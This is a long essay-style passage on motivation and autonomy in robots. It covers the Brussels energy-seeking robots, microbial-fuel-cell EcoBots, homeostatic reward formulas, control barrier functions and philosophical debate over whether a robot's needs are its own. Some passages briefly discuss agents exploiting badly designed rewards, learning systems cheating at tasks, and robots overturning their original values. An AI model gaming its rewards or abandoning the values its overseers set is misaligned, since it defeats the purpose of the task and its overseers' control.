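The second half of the sheepdog story makes the same point about belief. After ignoring another order to speed up, the robot suddenly races ahead, leaves the lame sheep behind and rounds up the others. Its designer later explains that it was a different model, "a bit more intelligent" than the first. McFarland is tempted to say that the robot realised what the shepherd wanted. He compares it with his dog, Border, who yips and stares at him when she wants to go out, and he is equally tempted to credit her with some understanding.

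We can at least ask the robot's designer how it works. Suppose the designer says that repeating an order to speed up within a minute switches off the rule about the flock. Then the robot did what the shepherd wanted without representing what he wanted. If the designer had instead given it a model of shepherds' aims, the case for saying it had beliefs would be stronger, but its behaviour in the field would have looked the same to the shepherd.

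### What would make the watchman accountable?

McFarland's book opens and closes with a humanoid traffic policeman. Bullock (2008), in *Do roboticists dream of intelligent sheep?*, explains that this raises the question of whether such a robot, instead of its designer, could be to blame for a fatal error. The same question can arise for robots that do less damage. Bullock notes that McFarland would rather give a robot guard dog a skunk-like stink squirter than a Taser, so suppose the watchman has a squirter and sprays the cleaner.

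If the watchman was following a table, it makes sense to complain to whoever wrote the table. If it evaluated the consequences first, the designer may not have foreseen this mistake, but still chose how much an intruder should count compared with a cleaner's clothes. McFarland thinks an accountable robot would need values of its own as well as those of its designers. It could learn to adjust its values, but he argues that this learning would have to depend on some values it could not change.

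Dennett disagrees about the last point. He sees no engineering reason why a robot could not eventually overturn even the values it started with, though he admits that building one might be unwise. He suggests that a robot may need this dangerous capacity to deserve punishment. Motivational autonomy doesn't require it. A robot watchman could decide each night whether to recharge its battery or investigate a noise at the gate, using a scale of values it couldn't question.

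### The Brussels robots by McFarland's criteria

The Brussels robots were motivationally autonomous in the looser sense. Energy debt and energy drain were reversible internal states that affected what the robots did, and no operator told a robot when to charge or push a box. The robots also obtained their own energy from the arena, though it is unclear how reliably.

They did not meet the stricter standard. In the 1994 version, Steels's team wrote every link between internal state and behaviour by hand, and the program never compared the likely results of going to the lamps with those of going to the charger. A robot with a given energy debt, energy drain and set of sensor readings always received the same changes to its motor speeds, so it was an automaton by McFarland's definition.

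The designers had not, however, written a rule for each state, as in the watchman's table. The robots' movements came from the combined effects of the six behaviour systems, so they were hard for even Steels's team to predict in detail. That does not mean the robots evaluated the consequences of their actions.

Steels had his own criterion for autonomy, and regarded a system as merely automatic if it could not form and adapt its own behaviour while operating. He thought most robots were automatic but not autonomous because their designers still controlled them. The 1994 robots seem to be automatic by this criterion too. The later robots with a work parameter are harder to classify, because they changed how much they worked after each recharge. Birk's physical robot, which learned its own couplings between sensors and motors, has a better claim to be autonomous in Steels's sense.

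It is less clear whether this kind of learning counts as motivational autonomy in McFarland's sense. A robot that raised its work parameter after a shortage was responding to the consequences of its earlier actions, and the new value affected what it did next. I would say the robot adapted to consequences without evaluating them beforehand, because it did not estimate how working more or less would affect the next recharge, although one could call the adjustment a crude evaluation.

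It is also uncertain whether the robots had explicit representations. Energy debt was an identifiable number, so the required physical item was there, but it is unclear whether it had a user. The program may have used the number as information about the battery, or the number may have been only one step in a procedure. McFarland's definition excludes a representation that is merely part of a procedure, but leaves open how much more a system must do with a number to count as its user. Nothing Steels reports about the robots' behaviour gives reason to think that they felt hungry when the number was high.

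## What have later robots added to the Brussels experiments?

The energy debt of a Brussels robot tracked a real battery and influenced what the robot did next. Later researchers have often studied real energy needs and their influence on behavior separately. A group in Bristol built robots that run on real food but have almost no choice about how to use the energy. At the University of Hertfordshire, Lewis and Cañamero's Nao chose between two needs, but both were only numbers in its program. The engineer Magnus Egerstedt starts from a task instead, and adds a condition that stops a robot from pursuing it so far that it can no longer recharge.

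### Robots that digest their food

A charging station supplies electricity that a robot can use at once, but much of the energy available outdoors is in plants and animals, which a robot would have to digest first. The Bristol group's early idea was for robots to collect slugs and carry them to a shared digester, which would turn them into methane for a fuel cell. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* calls this first attempt, Slugbot, an interesting but ultimately unsuccessful diversion. The group might have dropped the subject if one member had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells.

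A microbial fuel cell has two compartments separated by a membrane. In the first, bacteria digest food without oxygen, and some of the electrons they release pass to an electrode. These electrons flow through a wire to an electrode in the second compartment and can power a device on the way. Hydrogen ions from the bacteria cross the membrane and combine with the electrons and with oxygen from the air to form water. The bacteria use part of the energy to stay alive, so the robot gets only what is left.

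*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, a plastic-foam robot 27 centimetres across that carried eight microbial fuel cells. The bacteria came from sewage sludge, and the researchers put one dead fly in each cell. Each cell produced about 20 microwatts on average, so all eight produced roughly 160 microwatts, far too little to run the motors continuously.

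The robot therefore had to save energy before it could act. The cells charged a bank of capacitors, and when the stored energy reached an upper threshold, a circuit released it to the motors, two light sensors, a thermometer and a radio. The robot rolled about two centimetres towards a lamp, measured the temperature and transmitted the reading. When the stored energy fell to a lower threshold, everything switched off and the cells began recharging the capacitors.

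*Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, reports that the robot moved for two or three seconds about every 14 minutes and took around six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer runs on a single feeding of flies, it kept going for 11 days on average and covered two metres.

Melhuish and colleagues' table lists 150 robot moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three quarters. Their summary of the long runs instead gives one work cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days, which would mean more than a thousand moves. Fourteen minutes was probably the pace on fresh food, and the robot slowed down as the bacteria used up the flies. Over the 11 days it received about 9.5 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-kilogram bag by a metre. The flies had contained about 700 joules, so more than 98 per cent of their energy did not reach the robot.

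Melhuish and colleagues call this alternation of waiting and acting "pulsed behaviour" and point out that it makes doing nothing an important option. Suppose a robot saves enough energy for one short move every 14 minutes, but climbing over a cable takes as much energy as five moves. It can cross the cable only if it stands still for 70 minutes. If it always did the most useful thing it had enough energy for, it would keep spending its energy on short moves and never get across. Rules for choosing among the activities available now, such as the cue-deficit rule, would need an additional term for the value of waiting.

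EcoBot-II's designers set the two thresholds, and whenever the robot had enough energy, it carried out the same three tasks. Ieropoulos and colleagues describe it as idle in between. In McFarland's terms, the robot had some energy autonomy but no motivational autonomy, because nothing in its internal state could make it do one thing instead of another.

Ieropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that even its energy autonomy was partial. The researchers supplied the flies and added rainwater to the cells. They also had to moisten the air-exposed electrodes once a day for about the first five days.

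The group could have built a faster robot by making it somewhat less independent. With a chemical called ferricyanide in the second compartment instead of an electrode open to the air, the robot covered 50 centimetres in about two hours instead of six. But the reaction uses up the ferricyanide, and a robot could not easily find more in its surroundings. In bench tests, the cells using air also overtook those using ferricyanide after about a week. Over 27 days, fly-fed cells produced an average of 40 joules with air and 28 with ferricyanide. Air was therefore the better choice for a robot that had to run for weeks without supplies, although ferricyanide would have been better for a test lasting one afternoon.

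EcoBot-III, the next robot, took over more of the work that people had done for EcoBot-II. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. If the waste stayed inside, the microbes would poison themselves, according to Scientific American. A mechanism distributed sludge to the fuel cells, and a tray underneath returned the overflow to the vessel where food entered (Edwards, 2010). EcoBot-III ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention.

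Ieropoulos told Scientific American that the robot collects its own food and water from the environment. This suggests more foraging than the experiment involved, since his paper reports that the robot ran for a week when fed with sludge. The breakdown also shows that food, water and waste removal are not enough, because food cannot reduce the deficit caused by a worn part that the robot cannot replace.

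Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that EcoBot-III still used only one per cent of the chemical energy in its food. Burning the same material would yield more energy, but microbial fuel cells can use a wider variety of organic matter. A later Bristol robot, Row-bot, avoids part of the problem of finding food. IEEE Spectrum describes it as swimming and taking its energy directly from the water, with a microbial fuel cell as its stomach.

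### Needs that exist only in the program

The red and green balls that Lewis and Cañamero's Nao "ate" and "drank" supplied no energy. The researchers recharged its real battery between runs and let its joint motors cool. The robot's deaths were also simulated and did it no damage. It died 28 times in 130 runs, and an experiment with that many deaths would have been hard to run on a robot that depended on dead flies for energy.

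Lewis and Cañamero studied how strongly such a robot should respond to what it sees. They compared three fixed values of α, the weight their formula gives to visible resources, with an α that the simulated pleasure hormone raised after each bite. A high α encourages both opportunism and persistence, in which the robot keeps eating or drinking after the other need has become greater.

They tested the robot in an arena two metres square. In the easy version, food and drink were plentiful and visible from the start. In the divided version, a box blocked the view across the middle, with food on one side and drink on the other. There were ten runs for each setting, and each lasted six minutes unless the robot died first.

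Lewis and Cañamero measured discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100. They subtracted each of the two deficits from 100, multiplied the results, took the square root and subtracted that from 100. With deficits of 20 and 80, this gives a discomfort of 60, compared with an average of 50. If either deficit reaches 100, discomfort is also 100. They did not use the average because a robot that had died of thirst with no hunger would then score only 50.

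| Weight given to visible resources (α) | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Varied by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

In the easy arena, where no robot died, a higher fixed α was better. In the divided arena, the robots with the lowest α nearly always died, because they left each resource before taking enough to survive the search for the other. The robots with the highest α had the lowest average discomfort, yet more of them died than at the middle setting. They reduced one deficit a long way while the other came close to the limit. With only ten runs each, the difference between two deaths and four could easily be chance, but Lewis and Cañamero's explanation is plausible, since a robot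 dies when its largest deficit reaches the limit, even if its average deficit is low.

The hormone made the robot about as persistent as one with α fixed at 0.35, but no more opportunistic than one with α fixed at 0.1. No fixed α had this effect, and persistence and opportunism tended to rise together when α was fixed. The hormone separated them because most of it had gone by the time the robot was wandering again.

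The hormone did not help the robots survive, as half of those with it died in the divided arena. Lewis and Cañamero reply that they had not tuned its strength or duration. This is a fair point, and the comparison was also uneven because they tried three fixed values but only one version of the hormone. The experiment shows that the mechanism can control persistence and opportunism separately, which a designer might find useful, but not that it helps a robot live longer.

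In a third experiment, the arena contained six food balls and only two drink balls, and each bite reduced a deficit by 7 points instead of 10. Four of the ten robots died. Lewis and Cañamero then released extra hormone whenever a robot drank, whether or not it was thirsty, and only one died. When they linked the extra hormone to eating instead, three died.

They had expected extra pleasure from the scarce drink to reduce discomfort, and it did, from 57.6 to 50.1. To their surprise, extra pleasure from the plentiful food also reduced it, to 52.2. They attribute this to the robot eating for longer, which left it much thirstier than hungry when it finally found a drink. Thirst then remained its larger need for longer, and it drank more as well.

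The discomfort scores are stronger evidence than the deaths for Lewis and Cañamero's claim that such pleasure can help a robot stay viable. If the extra hormone had no effect on the risk of dying, a gap as large as the one between four deaths and one would still occur about three times in ten. They also mention the danger that a robot could get great pleasure from eating something that does little for its needs.

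### Rewards that depend on need

Lewis and Cañamero's robot did not learn. In most reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a fixed reward for an event, such as one point for every bite of food. This works badly for a machine with several needs, because it gets the same reward for eating when full as when starving.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning calculates the reward from the machine's internal state. The program has a preferred level for each internal variable and measures how far the machine is from all of them together. With two variables, energy and water, the distance is

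*D* = √[(energy deficit)² + (water deficit)²]

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose a robot's energy deficit is 60 and its water deficit is 80, so its distance from the preferred state is 100. A meal that supplies 30 units of energy would reduce the distance to about 85.4, for a reward of 14.6. A drink that supplies 30 units of water would reduce it to about 78.1, for a reward of 21.9. The drink earns more because water is the larger deficit. If the robot had no energy deficit, the same meal would push its energy 30 units above the preferred level and increase the distance from 80 to 85.4. The reward would be −5.4, so the robot would learn not to eat when it was full.

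The distance is the square root of the total harm that Sibly and McFarland used to derive their rule for animals. Learning lets the robot value actions that do not themselves reduce a deficit. For example, walking to the far side of an arena brings no immediate reward, and may bring a small penalty, but the robot can learn that a drink usually follows.

This reward also keeps a robot from gaining reward by letting itself get hungry again and again, as it could if it earned a fixed amount for every bite on an empty stomach. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a robot that drifts 50 units from its preferred state loses 50 points and gets only those 50 back when it recovers.

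In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues used a related reward. Their simulated agent had three drives, hunger, fatigue and curiosity, and could eat, rest in a shelter or interact with an object. It wandered until it came across an object and then chose one of the three behaviours. One part of its program, the critic, learned to predict future reward. Another, the actor, used the difference between that prediction and what happened to learn which behaviour to prefer. The agent took its preferred behaviour 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random.

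Cos and colleagues calculate reward as the agent's progress towards the comfortable state divided by the distance that remains, apart from a factor for how often the agent encounters objects. If hunger is the only drive and is measured from 0 to 1, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.1 gives 0.3/0.1 = 3. The same amount of food therefore brings six times the reward when the agent is nearly full. This is odd, because they start from the observation that animals enjoy food less as they fill up. When several drives differ, the formula favours the larger one, but it still gives the most reward for the last step to comfort.

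It also lacks the protection against cheating. If hunger rose from 0.1 back to 0.4, the agent would lose only 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, but it would gain 3 by eating again. Cos and colleagues ended each cycle when the agent became comfortable and restarted it in a random state, so their agent could not keep repeating this, but a robot that ran without interruption might learn to do so.

They tested the agent in three environments, with twenty simulation runs for each condition:

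| Environment | What objects allow | Behaviours needed to satisfy all drives |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Every object allows all three behaviours | 11 |
| Abundant | Every object allows interaction and either eating or shelter | 18 |
| Scarce | Every object allows only one behaviour | 26 |

The agent learned to satisfy its drives efficiently in all three environments. Its choices matched its most urgent drive 72 per cent of the time in the ideal environment and about 65 per cent in the abundant one. In the scarce environment, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. Cos and colleagues conclude that the way an agent turns its internal state into reward strongly influences how it adapts.

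Their results do not establish this. They varied the environment and how fast the internal variables decayed, but report no runs with a fixed reward for comparison. The factor for how often the agent encounters objects was constant within each environment, so it multiplied every reward by the same number, which doesn't change which choices are best. A simpler explanation for the agent's behaviour in the scarce environment is that if an object allows only eating, choosing to rest will fail however tired the agent is. An agent with a fixed reward for every successful behaviour would probably have learned this too.

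### Survival as a limit on the task

In all these systems, needs compete, so a strong enough attraction to one thing can outweigh a deficit in another. A robot that has to look after a forest or a field for months may need firmer protection. In *Robot ecology* (2018), Egerstedt and colleagues propose an approach for robots whose work takes longer than one battery charge. The designer specifies the conditions for the robot's survival, and the controller lets the robot pursue its task only in ways that meet those conditions.

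The mathematical tool is a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For energy, the number could be the charge the robot has left minus what it needs to reach the charger:

*h* = charge − cost of the trip home

The controller then limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as *h* gets smaller:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

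Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose a robot has 40 per cent of its charge left and is 30 metres from the charger, and each metre of driving uses half a percentage point. The trip home would use 15 points, so *h* is 25. With γ at 0.2 per minute, *h* may fall by at most 5 points a minute. Every metre the robot drives away lowers *h* by one point, half from the energy used and half from the longer trip home, so it may drive away at up to 5 metres a minute. When *h* has fallen to 5, the limit is 1 metre a minute.

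Driving towards the charger leaves *h* unchanged in this example, so the controller always permits it. A real robot's computer and sensors also use energy while it stands still, which slowly lowers *h* until the robot has to go home. For this to work, the designer should slightly overestimate the energy needed for the trip, so that the robot's safety margin grows a little with every metre it drives towards the charger.

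As long as the task stays within the limit, the controller doesn't interfere. If the task would break the limit, the controller can choose the permitted movement closest to what the task requires. Designers can also combine conditions with "and" and "or". For example, a robot in a garden with a pond and two chargers might have to stay out of the water and be able to reach at least one charger.

Egerstedt's approach never lets a robot cross the lethal limit, however urgent the work, whereas in Wawerla and Vaughan's model a robot should run its battery flat if the work is urgent enough. Under Egerstedt's approach, the owner gives up some work so that the robot survives over the long term.

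In the 2021 book *Robot Ecology*, Egerstedt also draws a broader lesson from ecology, that the richness of an organism's behaviour depends on the constraints its habitat imposes. Steels had made a similar point about the lamps in Brussels. Unlike the Brussels robots, which only had to survive, Egerstedt's also do useful work for people within the limits that survival sets.

His field robot is SlothBot, a slow, energy-efficient machine for monitoring the environment. Notomista (2023), in *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, gives climate change ecology as the main application of such long-lived robots. Slowness suits this work because a robot that measures gradual changes has little need for speed and can save energy by moving slowly.

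The proof that such a robot will not run out of energy holds only if the designer's model of the robot and its surroundings is right. If mud doubles the energy needed to travel each metre, or someone parks a van in front of the charger, a robot with a positive *h* may already be unable to get home. This limitation is serious because robots deployed for a long time will meet conditions that nobody planned for, which is the starting point of Notomista's dissertation, *Long-duration robot autonomy*.

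A slow robot also has less time to react when conditions change. O'Brien and Arkin, in *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System*, compare a robot that can respond to an hour-long event within five minutes with one that needs 45. The slower robot will struggle unless it can anticipate the event and set off early. Animals do this with circadian clocks, which prepare them for sunrise or nightfall before their senses or needs would prompt them to act.

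O’Brien and Arkin gave a simulated solar-powered robot, which monitored pests on a farm, a similar ability. It recorded how conditions such as sunlight changed over time and used these records to forecast the next hours. The tendency to carry out each behaviour then depended on the robot's internal state, what it sensed now and what it expected:

tendency = *G* × {*W*ₘ × internal state + (1 − *W*ₘ) × [*W*c × forecast + (1 − *W*c) × present conditions]}

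*G* sets the behaviour's general priority. *W*ₘ sets how much the robot's own state counts relative to its surroundings, and *W*c sets how much the forecast counts relative to the present.

As an invented example, let *G* be 1 and both weights 0.5. The robot's battery is 60 per cent full, so its need to charge is 0.4, and the sun is bright, so present conditions have a value of 0.8. If clouds are coming and this is the best time to charge, the forecast might have a value of 1, and the tendency to charge is 0.65. If even better sun is forecast for later, the value might be only 0.2, and the tendency drops to 0.45. If the tendency to look for pests is 0.55, the robot charges now in the first case and keeps looking for pests in the second, although its battery level and the present sunlight are the same.

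The 1994 Brussels robots could not make such forecasts. O'Brien and Arkin report that forecasts improved both the simulated robot's work and its use of energy. A person had to use past data to choose the type of forecasting model, but the robot could then adjust the model to new measurements by itself. A robot that relied completely on wrong forecasts could do worse than one without forecasts, so O'Brien and Arkin's formula lets a designer give some weight to what the robot currently senses.

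## Do the needs belong to the robot or to its designer?

A Brussels robot with a low battery headed for the charger because Steels's team had programmed it to multiply the attraction of blue light by its energy debt. If they had multiplied the attraction of yellow light instead, the program would have run just as smoothly, but the robot would have knocked against the boxes more and more persistently as its battery ran down, until it stopped among the lamps. "Find energy" therefore looks like another task the designers assigned, along with "go forward" and "keep away from walls". They also chose the battery, built the only charger that fitted it, and wired up the lamps that made the robot work for its energy. By this argument, the Brussels robots served researchers who wanted to watch robots look for energy, just as the robot that collects soda cans serves someone who wants a tidy office.

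One answer is that the team did not invent the robot's dependence on energy. They wrote the energy debt into the program, but the motors would have stopped on an empty battery whatever the program contained. The thirst of Lewis and Cañamero's Nao, by contrast, existed only as a number. An objector can accept that the robot requires energy and still deny that the need is its own, since a toaster also depends on electricity and nobody thinks it has an interest in staying plugged in.

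### Making laws and following them

Tim Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complains that roboticists had used the word "autonomous" so loosely that they had lost an important concept. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, he argues, an autonomous system makes its own laws, whereas the robots built so far only regulated themselves. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without help, but someone else chose that temperature. Similarly, a Brussels robot kept its battery charged, but to a standard set by its designers.

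The later robots with a work parameter would also fail this test, because each changed how much it worked by a fixed rule. If the team had let the robots change that rule too, the robots would have needed a further rule for doing so, and Smithers could ask who wrote that one. This makes his objection hard to answer, but the objection might also deny autonomy to people, who make their own rules with brains and upbringings they did not choose.

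Smithers had once used "autonomous" more loosely. In *Autonomy*, Tom Froese and colleagues quote his 1992 description of autonomous systems as those that achieve tasks in real environments "reliably and robustly". In 1997 he asked for more, partly for a practical reason. The places where people live have a stable layout but change constantly in detail, so a robot there will often meet situations that are new to it. Smithers thinks robots will have to make their own laws to deal with this.

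However, unexpected situations seem to require new means more than new ends. If someone blocks the corridor to the charger, the night watchman needs another route, but it doesn't need to reconsider whether charging is worthwhile. Birk's robot learned new connections between its sensors and motors while the standard by which it learned stayed the same.

Wheeler suggests a less demanding account, in which governance, for a machine, means control. The Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine, and a self-governing machine controls itself or some relevant aspect of its activity. On this account, whether a robot governs itself depends on what controls it now, not on who wrote its rules. No operator decided when a Brussels robot should charge, so it governed itself in that respect. But the thermostat also governs itself in this sense, so the account needs some way to distinguish it from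 the robot.

Margaret Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, provides one by making autonomy a matter of degree. She begins with two intuitions that seem to conflict. One is that a creature has less autonomy if its surroundings dictate what it does. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant in this way, explaining its winding path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. The other intuition, common among builders of behaviour-based robots, is that a machine carrying out a plan that someone put inside it is only a puppet. Boden reconciles them by asking how far:

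- the creature's own history, and not just its present surroundings, shapes its responses;
- its controlling mechanisms arose by themselves and did not come from outside;
- it can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively change them.

The 1994 robots had a little of what Boden looks for in a creature's history, because their energy debt depended on how far they had driven since the last charge. The work parameter added more, because it let two robots with identical programs come to respond differently to the same lamp.

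It is harder to say how far the robots' control arose by itself. Boden counts behaviour as arising by itself if it emerges from simple rules that do not mention it, as flocking does when simulated birds follow three rules about their neighbours. Parking in the charger, the robots' way of getting energy, emerged similarly, but their need for energy did not.

She goes further with an example from evolutionary robotics, in which a program generates variations of a robot's control network and keeps the ones that perform best. Some simulated robots started with both eyes and whiskers. If a robot didn't need its whiskers for the task, they could lose their connections to the network, and the eyes could take over the spare neurons. No engineer decided that the robot should do without whiskers, although the experimenters did choose the task.

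Boden's account is a good reply to the claim that a designed machine must be a puppet, but it helps less in deciding whose needs the machine serves. An office robot could do well on all her criteria and still collect cans only because the office manager wants them collected.

Boden later denied that computers have motivation, according to Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018). The post says she was right that no computer of the time had anything quite like human motivation, but calls her explanation of why computers couldn't have it unconvincing. It also argues that a machine could get out of control without human motives, since learning systems had already found unforeseen ways to cheat at their tasks.

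### A body that has to keep making itself

Other critics look at what the robot is made of. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) define an autonomous system as several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". By identity they mean, in part, that the processes form a closed network in which each depends on at least one other. Conditions are precarious if each process would run down without the network, even if nothing else in its physical surroundings changed.

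A living cell fits this definition. Its enzymes help to make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. If the network stops, the enzymes break down and nothing replaces them. Bich (2024) similarly describes living systems as made of soft components that constantly degrade. An animal therefore needs food to keep rebuilding its body as well as to move, and if it stops eating for long enough, its body breaks down.

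A Brussels robot did not make its own parts, such as its wheels and motors, and the parts did not make one another. They could sit in a drawer for a year and still work. The robot stopped when its battery went flat, but somebody could recharge it a month later and it would head for the nearest coloured light. The "lethal" limit in models of such robots is lethal only because the models include nobody who could recharge the robot.

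Froese and colleagues make a related criticism, that most research on artificial agents shows how a machine can stay within limits somebody else has defined, and very little shows how such limits could arise from the machine's own workings. The Nao is an especially clear example, since a programmer picked the deficit of 100 at which it "died". In Brussels the battery at least set a physical limit, though the team had picked the battery.

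Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that a machine whose designer has fully specified its identity can only follow the laws in its design, however well it adapts. They do not rule out artificial autonomy, because a designer could instead try to create the conditions for an autonomous system to form and maintain itself.

Researchers in San Sebastián led by Alvaro Moreno doubt that this can be done with robots. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) summarise the group's argument in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (autopoiesis is the self-production found in living cells). A robot's building blocks are inert, so its designer must always supply more organisation than the robot generates. Molecules, however, are already active and can combine to produce new kinds of activity. Moreno's group therefore expects this sort of autonomy to require complex chemistry.

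Froese and Di Paolo reply that metabolism may be only one way for a system to sustain an identity. The activity of a nervous system might be another, and in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether a habit could count as such an identity. Someone who always takes the same path to work strengthens the habit each time she walks it, and the habit keeps her taking that path, but it fades if she stops. A robot's habits could be precarious in this sense, even though its wheels don't need to be used to persist.

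Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also look for an agent's standards in its behaviour. They explain error as a failure of coordination among the agent's own goals and its practised ways of perceiving and moving, without appealing to evolution. Their main example is an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and reaches there again after watching someone hide it in another.

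The Brussels robots did produce one pattern that sustained itself. When two robots settled into an unequal division of the work, each robot's work parameter depended on the other's, and removing either robot would have ended the arrangement. But the pattern belonged to the pair and gave neither robot a new need. Froese and Di Paolo's own simulation also fell short of their criteria. They admit that in most evolutionary robotics, the experimenter still decides what counts as an individual.

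The EcoBots allow a different reply, because they carried bacteria that really would die without food, so part of each robot was precarious. But the bacteria maintained only themselves and not the wheels, so it is not clear that their need for food was also the robot's.

This objection should not rest entirely on the fact that a robot can be restarted. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that often live in moss, can dry out until they show no measurable metabolism and then revive when they get wet. Di Paolo and Iizuka could answer that a tardigrade, unlike a robot, built its own body and will go back to maintaining it. That difference is real, but the objection then depends on self-production, which does not seem to be enough on its own. By their own account, a cycle of chemical reactions can sustain itself in a closed network without having the basis for behaviour that a self-built body provides.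 When such a cycle runs out of ingredients, it stops, much as the robot does.

Froese and colleagues also mention a more gradual view from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, that a system is autonomous to the degree that it actively contributes to its own persistence. A Brussels robot contributed by keeping itself active for longer than one battery charge would have allowed, but it did nothing to maintain its parts.

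### Can a machine want anything?

In *Machine wanting* (2013), Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions. He concludes that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that did only logic would never want anything. On his web page *Teleology*, he imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging at it. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because none of these facts implies that it should mind. McShea takes the idea from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason could only serve the passions.

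McShea thinks that many machines have goals, though the point above can sound like a denial that they do. He proposes that all goal-directed systems share a structure in which a small entity moves inside a larger field that guides it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound coming from a ship. If something pushes it off course, the sound still guides it back, and it can start from anywhere the sound reaches. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) rejects the idea that only living things have goals. Its other examples include self-driving cars that find their way by signals from cell towers.

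McShea suspects that human wants have the same structure. A want would be a kind of large neural field that changes slowly and guides thought and behaviour "from above" while leaving them some freedom. Someone who sets out to post a letter may stop to pick up the newspaper, answer the phone and drive round a closed road, but the want persists and she gets to the post office. McShea says he is speculating. He thinks a machine might not need a physical field, because a program could contain one process inside another virtually. An ordinary computer could then simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he also sees reasons to think physical containment works better, in which case engineers may need a new kind of hardware.

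By McShea's criteria, a Brussels robot approaching the charger was goal-directed. The blue light reached it wherever it could see the station, and guided it back if another robot knocked it aside. It is less clear whether the robot's energy debt resembled a want. Energy debt did change slowly compared with the motor speeds, and it strengthened the response to blue light without fixing every turn. But a want in McShea's sense would surround the processes that produce behaviour, and energy debt was one number that directly affected only one of the six behaviour systems. The other five could run regardless of it.

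McShea's argument about logic doesn't apply to these robots. Their program used energy debt to change the motor speeds, much as hunger changes how readily an animal looks for food, rather than inferring from facts that they ought to charge. Even a computer that ran only a logic program would be a physical object full of changing voltages. Propositions may be unable to produce wants, but it doesn't follow that a machine that processes them can't have any. By allowing for virtual containment, McShea seems to accept that how a program is organised could matter more than whether it uses logic.

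His theory also leaves open whether the goal of sinking the ship belongs to the torpedo that homes in on it or to the navy that wants it sunk.

### Natural selection as a designer

McFarland treats natural selection as a designer without a mind or purposes, and compares animals directly with machines designed by engineers. This comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks an installed need can't be one's own. A fox did not decide to need food or to hunt when its stomach is empty. Natural selection linked hunger to hunting, just as Steels's team linked energy debt to blue light. If the robot's need belongs to its designers for this reason, the fox has no needs of its own either.

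McShea's distinction between origin and mechanism supports McFarland here. McShea writes that selection explains how a bacterium came to swim towards food but does not guide the bacterium while it swims. Similarly, Steels's team did not steer their robots after switching them on.

The team wanted something from the robot, whereas natural selection had no purpose in shaping the fox, but this difference is not enough to show that the robot's needs belong to the team. A dairy cow has a large appetite partly because breeders wanted more milk, and producing more milk takes more feed. Yet she is the one who starves if the farmer forgets to feed her, and her hunger is as much her own as a wild animal's.

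The reverse case also counts against the objection. If a landslide in a scrapyard happened to throw together an exact copy of a Brussels robot, the copy would have no designer, so its need for energy could not belong to one. But anyone who doubted that the original had a stake in finding the charger would have the same doubts about the copy, so the origin of the need makes little difference in either case.

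### Would customers be the source of its purposes?

McFarland sets his imaginary robots in a market, where nobody will buy a robot that doesn't pay for itself. Animals are under similar pressure to be economical. They have many ways of protecting themselves and getting what they need, but in the long run the benefit of each must justify the resources it uses.

For example, suppose a robot watchman costs €20,000, lasts five years and saves its owner €6,000 a year in wages. The owner saves €30,000 in all and so gains €10,000. Armour would cost another €12,000 and prevent €1,000 of damage a year. The armoured robot would save €35,000 and cost €32,000, so it would still pay for itself, but the owner would gain only €3,000. Most customers would buy the plain robot, and the manufacturer would stop making the armoured one. A mussel with an unnecessarily thick shell could lose out to its neighbours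 in the same way, because it could have used the material and energy to grow or breed.

Customers would therefore help to decide what later watchmen were like. If every model on sale recharged in the afternoon, this might be because customers wanted a full battery by nightfall. But an animal's habitat shapes it in a similar way, and a polar bear's purposes do not belong to the Arctic. The market would explain why the robot had its priorities, but the customers' reasons would not be part of what drove it from moment to moment.

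Customers, unlike a habitat, have purposes and buy the robot to serve those purposes. An owner can also change her robot's priorities after buying it, for example by adjusting the discount factor in Wawerla and Vaughan's model. This gives her a much stronger claim to be the source of what it does. But she would have the same power over a robot she found in the street, so her claim comes from her control over the robot, not from the market.

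Natural selection does not favour survival for its own sake, and neither does the market, which favours a robot's survival only as a means to profit. Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards, much like a robot that does best to work until its battery is empty.

The Brussels robots never had to earn money. The nearest thing they had to a customer was the laboratory, which kept rebuilding them because they were useful for research.

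### Values a robot could give up

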